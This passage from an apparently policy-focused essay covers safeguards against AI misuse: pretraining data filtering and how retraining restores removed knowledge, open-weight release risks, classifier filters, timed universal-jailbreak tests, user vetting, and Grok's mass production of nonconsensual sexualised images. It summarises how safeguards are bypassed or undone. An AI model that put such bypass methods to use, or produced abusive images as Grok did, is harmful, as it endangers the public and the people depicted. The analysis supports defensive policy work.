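Finally, they tested whether the filtered models had lost the unwanted knowledge and kept everything else. The loss is hard to measure because a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. On the original WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest of four answers scores 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, where the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. The filtered models showed no overall decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

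### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of spotting harmful documents. A large Claude model scored best, but running it on the whole collection would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller one. Adding the large model as a second check made the filter worse. They had compared the methods on made-up documents, which they suspect did not resemble real training text.

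The filter cut the model's score on a harmful-knowledge test from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on the other tests. The company describes this as a 33 percent reduction because guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The result is modest because the unfiltered model did not do much better than guessing, and the filtered one kept two-thirds of that margin. The experiment did not test whether retraining would restore the removed knowledge.

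The developers could have filtered more strictly, but a filter that removes too much first weakens a model's ordinary knowledge of biology and chemistry. This mainly harms students and scientists.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training text for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Before release, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would advance the biology capabilities of open models.

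Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss as a capable attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. The retrained model generally scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High capability level. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small and released the model.

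The comparison with other open models was conservative, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, and retraining could have improved them too. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and cut them off, but it has no such control over gpt-oss. An open model can therefore be riskier than a hosted one of the same ability.

In these tests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut in biology data. This is discouraging for filtering, because halving some of the data seems to have made little difference. That is plausible, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

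### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

Brown wanted lock standards to specify how many minutes a lock must withstand attack. The equivalent for a filtered model is how much retraining it takes to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given protections after pretraining.

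Methods of the second type, such as "unlearning" and "tamper-resistant training", start with a finished model and try to suppress or scramble its dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that recovering it takes almost as much work as training a new model. The aim is sensible, but so far the results have been poor. O'Brien and colleagues report that people could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of retraining, whereas their own test ran for 10,000 steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best methods, failed quickly even when they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text.

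Several groups have since tried to improve on filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so a news article with one medical sentence kept the rest of its text. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content as a stand-in for dangerous material. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model was also slightly worse at biology.

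After the same refusal training, models trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because unfamiliar material is easy to tell from familiar material. This counts against some researchers' worry that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognise questions about it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model on filtered text, but regularly run a training step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related method, mixing false biology into the training text, but it often raised the model's score on the dangerous-knowledge test.

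Much of the concern about biology involves models that learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish these models openly, and filtering the training data has been their main safeguard. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models without viral proteins. The models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others, but a little retraining restored the lost ability. Wei, Siegel and Henderson raise similar concerns about Evo 2, an open DNA model, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

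| Study | Knowledge removed | Largest model (parameters) | Retraining needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology close to bioweapons | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.1 million tokens after filtering alone, 2.1 million with the reverse steps |
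| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |

The numbers in the table are not comparable. Filtering alone withstood about 3,000 times as many tokens in the first study as in the third. The models differ in size and subject, but the difference in tests probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting tokens when a model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one does, which it may do partly by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues test the model with questions about specific facts. Until researchers agree on a test, readers can learn little from a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant."

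The largest figure, 305 million tokens, is about 0.06 percent of the model's pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would now cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text would be the real obstacle. The WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection with real weapons knowledge might be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues also decided not to publish the documents their filter had removed.

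Filtering therefore protects best where the removed material is rare and takes expertise to assemble. Removing protein sequences gives almost no protection because they are in public databases. Removing weapons knowledge may give substantial protection, but O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how the effort of assembling that material relates to how well retraining on it works.

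The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models resist retraining better. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, larger models were harder to retrain. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, models protected by filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens of retraining whether they had 113 million parameters or nine times as many, although the reverse steps worked better at larger sizes. The larger version of gpt-oss is about 17 times the size of the largest model in the table, so the tests provide little evidence on whether filtering would protect a leading open model.

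### Knowledge that filtering cannot keep out

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

A person who can find the right passage hardly needs the model to answer a question with a one-line answer. They may still need it for a long project that involves combining many sources, correcting mistakes and planning the next step, and models keep improving at these tasks. O'Brien has warned on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models improve, and he worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

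(The same weakness makes filtering cheaper for lawful users. A virologist can give a filtered model the relevant papers and get useful help with them, though not as conveniently as from a model that already knew the field.)

Filtering also seems to work only on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which models trained without abusive or toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them doesn't learn it, whereas a tendency to be abusive doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

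Hacking is difficult to filter for a similar reason. When Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, it barely improved. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising ideas, problems that have little to do with security. If hacking ability is largely the ability to program and to persist, a developer could only remove it by making the model worse at programming, which few customers would want. Defenders also need much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. Fraud is harder still to filter, because writing a dishonest business letter takes the same skill as writing an honest one.

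Some researchers are trying to separate dangerous knowledge inside the model instead of leaving it out. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, which adds a removable compartment to the model for each sensitive subject. For example, when the model reads text on virology, only the virology compartment learns from it. After training, the developer can delete the compartment or leave it in. With four subjects, one training run gave 16 possible versions of the model.

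GRAM would suit a company that wants to publish a model openly without its sensitive compartments and host the full version for vetted customers. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, it resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. Anthropic has not used it in any of its products, and concedes that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

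### A stock of models that never shrinks

Car fleets become more secure against theft partly because people scrap old cars. Once every new car had an immobiliser, thieves had fewer unprotected cars to steal each year. An unfiltered open-weight model, by contrast, stays available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

Users switch to new models faster than drivers replace their cars, because better models appear every few months. If every new open model were filtered, most people would probably be using a filtered one within a year or two. But a model is a tool, so someone who wants to misuse one will pick the most capable unprotected model ever published. The danger depends on how capable that model is, and later releases can't make it less capable.

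An open-weight model should become less useful for hacking as companies repair the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to grow a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way.

The effect of filtering one model therefore depends on how capable it is compared with other open models. If it is the strongest, the best unfiltered model is still a weaker, earlier one until somebody publishes an unfiltered rival. If an equally strong unfiltered model already exists, filtering another achieves very little against a determined person, who can download the unfiltered one. That is easier than switching from OxyContin to heroin, which required people who had misused OxyContin to find a dealer.

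OpenAI used the same reasoning in the other direction when it decided that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of the open models already available. Each developer can truthfully say this while the best available open model still gets steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

### The leading open models

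Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, matched the best hosted models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by six to ten months.

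The models' safeguards barely hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the testers easily got around its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* likewise reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind them on safety.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came next. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, according to the news site TechInformed. The leading American models averaged about 76 percent, The Decoder reports, but the agencies had switched off their usual protections, whereas Kimi K3 attempted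 the offensive work with its own safeguards in place. Moonshot has since published the weights.

The best open models still trail the best hosted ones, particularly on the hardest tasks, which gives defenders some months to prepare. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two hosted models made in April 2026.

All of this evidence is about hacking, where filtering helps least. Little is known about whether the leading open models have had biology filtered out. In 2025 several developers mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". Users usually have no way to check whether a model has been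 filtered, whereas car buyers can look up whether a car has an immobiliser.

Z.AI slowed the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues say that Z.AI first gave access to vetted security firms, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account. A staged release like this gives defenders a head start and lets the company stop at any point before it publishes the weights. After that, it cannot recall the model, as with any other open-weight release.

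### The case for open release

Users want the permanence that worries safety researchers. If a hospital or a small firm builds on an open model, the provider cannot change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, without sending patients' records or trade secrets to another company. Groups that the large companies neglect can adapt an open model to their own language or profession.

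Open models are also cheap. UK AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 a run on the hosted Claude models, about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help criminals too, but far more people use models for ordinary work. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that a ban on Chinese open models would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' models. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

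Open-weight models also help safety research, some of which needs direct access to a model's parameters. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model in ways that a hosted one does not allow. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. Defenders can run open models on their own networks without depending on a handful of companies. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. They have an interest in saying so, since Z.AI's business includes open models, but UK AISI lists many of the same benefits.

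Most benefits of open release do not depend on the model knowing how to make a weapon. The best argument for filtering is therefore that, for under 1 percent of the cost of training, a developer can make at least one kind of misuse harder and keep nearly all of those benefits. This argument does not extend to hacking, because defenders need the same ability as attackers. For hacking, the developer's real choices are to release the model, delay it or keep it hosted.

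Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. American models that were safer and better could draw ordinary users away from less protected ones, but somebody planning an attack would have no reason to switch. A Chinese rule would reach further because it would apply to the developers of most of the leading open models, much as the European directive applied to every carmaker selling in Europe. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability", and that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

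## Filters, identity checks and staged access for hosted models

The provider of a hosted model, unlike the publisher of an open-weight one, can check each request and refuse it. Makers of photocopiers and image software built a similar check years before today's chatbots, to stop people from copying banknotes. A copier, like a hosted model, is a tool product, so the person the makers want to stop is the user, who wants the check to fail.

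### Machines that refuse to copy money

Central banks first tried to deter photocopying by printing fine patterns on banknotes that come out visibly distorted in a low-resolution copy, according to Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006). Sharper copiers made these patterns useless. Manufacturers of colour photocopiers then added a feature that stops the machine from printing if it detects the "EURion constellation", a pattern of small circles that many countries have added to their notes. Makers of image software, home printers and scanners later added similar checks.

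The check for computers took about four years to develop. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised the work in May 2000, and by March 2004 a working group of 27 central banks and note printers had the Counterfeit Deterrence System ready. It stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004).

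The central banks got counterfeit-deterrence code into products by asking companies to include it. A Fed spokeswoman said in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) that the Federal Reserve approached the industry and the central banks' group gave the code away free. Several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that Photoshop will not open detailed images of banknotes, and that Adobe included the block at the central banks' request.

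Photoshop's banknote check seems to have hurt Adobe mainly by annoying its customers. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* reports that they filled the company's message boards with complaints about censorship, and that some feared Adobe would block copyrighted or adult images next. Adobe said the check slowed Photoshop by "just a fraction of a second". The central banks had tried to head off such complaints. The system cannot track what anyone does with a computer, and artists who need a picture of a banknote can get one from the central bank, subject to its rules.

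There is very little evidence on whether the banknote check reduced counterfeiting. The 2004 announcement gave no figures. The Fed's spokeswoman would not say how many companies used the code, because of confidentiality agreements, so outside researchers do not know which products had the check or from when. Van Ours and Vollaard could estimate the effect of the Dutch immobiliser only because they knew whether each car had one and from when. Counterfeiting may also have changed because the notes themselves became harder to forge. My guess is that the check deters casual counterfeiters with a scanner but does little to stop criminals with a printing press or a version of Photoshop that predates it.

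Banknotes are also about the easiest thing to block, because every genuine note of a given type looks the same and the issuer can print a mark on it that machines can detect. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for a detailed copy, so a copier can block copying regardless of the user's intent. Dangerous questions can't be marked this way, and a question about a lethal dose may come from a nurse or a poisoner.

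### Training a classifier to judge requests

AI developers therefore have to build a system that judges content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. Researchers begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with on a subject such as chemical weapons. A language model then writes large numbers of example requests and answers, both allowed and disallowed, and the researchers train classifiers on them. If the danger changes, they can rewrite the list and train again.

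Two classifiers screen the main model's requests and answers without changing the model. One checks the user's request before the model answers it. The other checks the answer as the model produces it, and can cut it off.

The researchers measured how much the classifiers inconvenienced ordinary users on 5,000 conversations picked at random from Anthropic's public chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Nearly all of these were presumably false refusals, since few people ask a chatbot for chemical weapons. Because the count is so small, the true increase could easily be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

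An average also doesn't show which users get refused. A chemistry teacher might trigger the classifier every week, while someone planning a holiday probably never will. The conversations came from free and Pro accounts, so they provide little evidence about laboratories and companies that use the model through its API.

The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, assuming an efficient set-up. The researchers had already reduced the overhead by basing the classifiers on a smaller model. The increase is large compared with Adobe's fraction of a second, and the provider needs the extra computing for every conversation, including harmless ones.

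Most of the changes in the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), address that extra computation. Exchanges are now checked first by a "linear probe", a tiny classifier that adds very little computation because it uses the main model's internal activity, which the servers already compute. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a larger, separate classifier. The developers of the filters for pretraining data saved computation in the same way.

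The new classifiers also evaluate the request and the answer together, because the answer alone can be ambiguous. A list of quantities and temperatures, for example, might or might not be a recipe for bread.

The researchers compared four systems, from the older pair of classifiers to the version now in use, by counting the serious weaknesses that hired or volunteer testers found per thousand attempts. The version in use had the lowest rate and needed the least computing. The researchers called its refusal rate in the first week of live traffic "acceptable".

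This is a fair way to compare systems that received different amounts of testing, but the result depends on who did the testing. The researchers counted attempts only from users who had more than 5 percent of their requests refused, to exclude people who were not really attacking. Testers in a later round may also have been more or less skilled than those in an earlier one, or have learned from it. Like any laboratory test of a lock, the result measures how hard the safeguard is to beat, but not how much misuse it prevents.

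### Minutes to pick a lock, hours to defeat a safeguard

The criminologist Ekblom (1997), in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, proposed the kind of timed standard that Brown later recommended, with the example of a lock that must "resist expert picking for 20 minutes". Such a measure would allow comparisons between chatbot companies. Ekblom favoured it because it encourages variety, and because a standard that specifies the parts lets a maker fit the cheapest ones that comply and then disclaim responsibility when they fail.

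Testers of physical security already measure how long products withstand attack. ESSA's *Burglary Standard Concepts*, a trade association paper, distinguishes standards that prescribe the construction, such as a wall's thickness, from those that rely on attack times in minutes. Outside testing matters because makers overrate their own products. According to BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry*, more than 95 percent of security products perform worse than the manufacturer expected when first submitted. BRE is paid to certify such products, so it has an interest in the figure, but even half that rate would be a good reason for outside testing.

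The closest AI equivalent to such a test is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025. The institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

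The testers eventually bypassed the safeguards, as they have with every system they have tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The 40-fold rise is real progress, but the experts found and applied an already published technique in the first test, while in the second they had to invent one. If the new technique leaked, the next attacker would presumably need only minutes, as with the first system, until the company blocked it. Ekblom saw the same pattern in car theft, where the discoveries of a few skilled professionals spread to many amateurs.

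A useful standard for AI models would therefore need two numbers, the hours an expert needs to find a new way past the safeguards and the time the company takes to notice and fix it. UK AISI credits part of the recent progress to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. Some companies pay outsiders who report these jailbreaks.

Seven hours may also give less protection than 20 minutes at the kerb, because an attacker at home can spread them over a weekend. A writer in Security Matters, a trade magazine, argues that a physical barrier that holds up an intruder for ten minutes achieves little if nobody raises the alarm for the first eight, and even less if the guards take 15 minutes to arrive. Delay likewise protects an AI model only if the provider notices a string of blocked requests and acts against the account.

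The results for the two timed systems also make safeguards look stronger than they typically are. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and the institute found the same model's safeguards much easier to bypass on others. The model answered some malicious requests without any trick. Some other recently released systems could be bypassed with basic techniques that anyone can look up.

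More capable models were not reliably better protected. Across the systems in a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it withstood attacks. The institute thinks the effort and money a company puts into its defences matter most. That is encouraging for standard-setters, since a company that falls short can presumably fix this by putting in more.

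Spending on filters helps less where harmful and harmless requests look alike. UK AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to defend. Few people need a recipe for a nerve agent, but a security engineer testing a company's network asks for much the same help as somebody breaking into it. A classifier strict enough to stop the intruder would also stop the engineer, so providers have started to ask who is making hacking requests.

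### Bans and identity checks

The simplest check on users is to ban those who misuse the model. UK AISI lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies use, alongside refusal training and classifiers. Bans make a long attack risky, because an attacker who keeps triggering the classifier can lose the account.

Banning an AI account works much like blacklisting a phone by its IMEI. Phone operators' shared blacklist reaches about 10 percent of the world's networks, while an account ban applies at only one company unless companies share it. An account is also easier to replace than an IMEI, because changing an IMEI takes some skill and a banned user may need only a new email address.

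UK AISI does not describe any arrangement for AI companies to tell each other whom they have banned. The example of mobile phones suggests why one would be hard to set up. Mobile networks could build a shared list because every phone has a serial number in a common format, and AI accounts have no such identifier. Companies could match people by payment card or phone number, but they would be sharing personal data about customers, some of whom had done nothing wrong.

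Apple's worry about malicious blocking has a counterpart here, because AI companies could block legitimate users by mistake. A virologist whose account trips a classifier too often might lose access to one service, but could complain and use another in the meantime. If companies shared a list of blocked users, there would be no other service. Appeals would have to be quick and clear the person's name with every company. Phone networks have had two decades to practise this, unlike AI companies.

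Sharing attackers' techniques raises fewer of these problems, since a description of an attack needn't name the attacker. It would also let one company fix a weakness that another had found.

Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, because an attacker can invent any number of names for new accounts but has a limited number of passports. The checks also let a provider allow more to people it has reason to trust, which a blacklist cannot do. OpenAI built its programme for security professionals on that idea. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, the company says access should depend on who is using a tool, how they use it and what trust signals are available, and not only on limits that apply to everyone.

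Vetting and monitoring users reduces their privacy. People could be reassured that the banknote system tracked nobody, but a provider that vets its users has to know who they are, and it has to see what they do to enforce its terms. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI may limit access to its less restricted models for customers whose data it does not keep and for people who come through another company's platform. A hospital with strict data rules could therefore have to choose between confidentiality and the best tool for defending its network.

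### Giving the strongest models to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos, to organisations it had chosen, and OpenAI expanded an existing programme for vetted users. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on April 7 that Anthropic feared the new model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave a preview of it to a group of technology and security firms through Project Glasswing.

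The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model this good.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on June 2 the company invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and telephone companies and health care providers, which were mostly missing from the first group.

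OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is open to individuals as well as organisations. On April 14 OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less on security work.

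| | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Model, spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers |
| Who has access | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| How they qualify | Invitation, then security requirements | Application, with checks on identity and trustworthiness |
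| Permitted use | Defensive security work | Whatever scope OpenAI has approved |

According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation, the defensive work they want to do and the account they will use. OpenAI weighs the risk, the purpose and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and it does not approve everyone.

Under the contract, if anyone uses a customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover whatever OpenAI has to pay as a result. The liability cap in the customer's ordinary contract does not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt, and official users have separate terms that allow only lawful, authorised defensive work. The clause resembles the liability shift for chip cards because it puts the loss on the party best able to guard the login.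 A large bank can bear that risk much more easily than a two-person security firm.

Anthropic has kept its restrictions through several later versions of the model. The product page for the latest, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists Mythos 5 as available only to a small group of vetted partners and says access to version 5.1 "remains limited". According to the page, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations once the government approved. Organisations that rely on staged access can therefore lose it because of a government decision.

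Anthropic released a version of the same model to the public in September. It describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's third-party guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable declines high-risk requests about hacking or the life sciences, or passes them to one of the company's Claude Opus models, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers. Anthropic can therefore sell the model to everyone while reserving its dangerous capabilities for vetted users, but anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets something close to Mythos without the vetting.

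### Whether the head start worked

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by early June, about 200 for each of the original 50 partners. That is strong evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks the restrictions prevented. A flaw remains open to attack until someone writes a fix and users install it, and the total does not show how many flaws were fixed and the fixes installed. No one can know how many of the flaws criminals would have found and used if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

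A head start helps defenders most if it lasts long enough for repairs to spread. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn that a capability exists and when attackers can use it cheaply. For hosted models, it lasts until a rival releases an equally good model without the restrictions or until open-weight models, which are some months behind, catch up. A few months is enough time to fix a web browser, which updates itself, but probably not a water company's control equipment.

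Vetting also leaves some defenders out. Two hundred organisations is a small share of those that run software worth attacking, and most of the others have to wait for a partner to repair the products they use. OpenAI's programme extends to individual professionals, but each person it admits adds a login that a criminal could steal and a vetting decision that the company may have got wrong. OpenAI can at least withdraw access from someone who abuses it.

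### One company's customers

A provider that finds a weakness in any of these safeguards can repair it for every user at once, which carmakers could never do with the steering lock. Ekblom advised designers to assume that any protection would eventually fail and to make it easy to repair. He held up software as the model, since replacing half the cars on British roads took about ten years. His paper *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles* describes an electronic payment scheme that planned to introduce a new chip every two years to stay ahead of criminals.

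These controls are therefore feasible. Classifiers already run on live traffic, and their costs are falling. Online services routinely ban users, and two of the largest companies now vet the users of their strongest models. But none of these measures stops a person from going to another provider. UK AISI's weakest systems, whose safeguards could be bypassed with well-known techniques, were on the market at the same time as its strongest, so someone refused by a strong system can open a weak one in another browser tab. British car thieves could likewise choose an easier target in 1971, when new cars had steering locks and old ones did not.

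The central banks got round this problem by offering the whole industry the same free component. Governments could try something similar by paying for a classifier that any provider could install. It would cover only the few subjects, such as the synthesis of chemical weapons, where almost no lawful user would notice the filter. A free classifier would help smaller companies, which may not be able to afford their own.

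It would also give every company the same safeguard, so a way around one could work on all of them. Ekblom calls this the "crack one house and you've cracked them all" problem. A shared minimum, with each company adding its own classifier, would avoid the worst of this. It would still not cover companies in countries that declined to take part, or anyone running a downloaded model.

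## Image generators and sexual images made without consent

A provider that can screen every request can also choose not to. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the image editor of its chatbot Grok directly into X, Musk's social network. A stranger could now take an ordinary photograph from somebody's post, have Grok sexualise it and publish the result on the same site, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Users did this to a very large number of women and to some children. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since taken over xAI, so the latest lawsuits name SpaceX.)

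### How many images

The Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41 percent, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9. It judged 65 percent of the sample to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of them showed children. CCDH's share is higher than the newspaper's partly because CCDH also counted images of men and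 children.

CCDH's estimate for children is the less certain of its two figures. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. CCDH also used AI to help sort the images, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

The two counts of sexualised images do not show how many depicted a real person who had not agreed, and some of the images probably showed imaginary adults. But both counts cover only what Grok posted on X and leave out anything people made in the separate Grok app.

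The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Much of the material was therefore probably not nude, which affects the choice of safeguard.

### The repair, in stages

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Requiring payment might deter a few people, since it makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't limit which edits the tool will make. Virginia's attorney general says people kept producing abusive images after the change.

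On January 14 X announced a technical block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block applied to paying and non-paying users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Musk wrote the same day that Grok was still supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults if the user had switched on explicit content.

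Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, called the block "a welcome development" but continued its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). About a week later, the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing real people in images. In late January, a European Commission official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission.

The block still let some images through months later. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were available on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before it sued in November.

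It is much harder to say whether the number of images fell. CCDH's count stops five days before the January 14 block, and AI Forensics' stops almost two weeks before it. The later evidence is individual images that got through, which show that the block was imperfect but not how many images it stopped. The number on X probably fell a good deal, because the surge depended on Grok fulfilling almost any request. Repeating CCDH's random sample for a later two-week period would settle the question.

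The company blames the users, saying in a statement that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten its safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

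Some users surely worked to get sexual images out of Grok, but that cannot explain most of the 3 million it produced in 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes people getting the images with simple text requests. It also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, a year in which the chatbot reached an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

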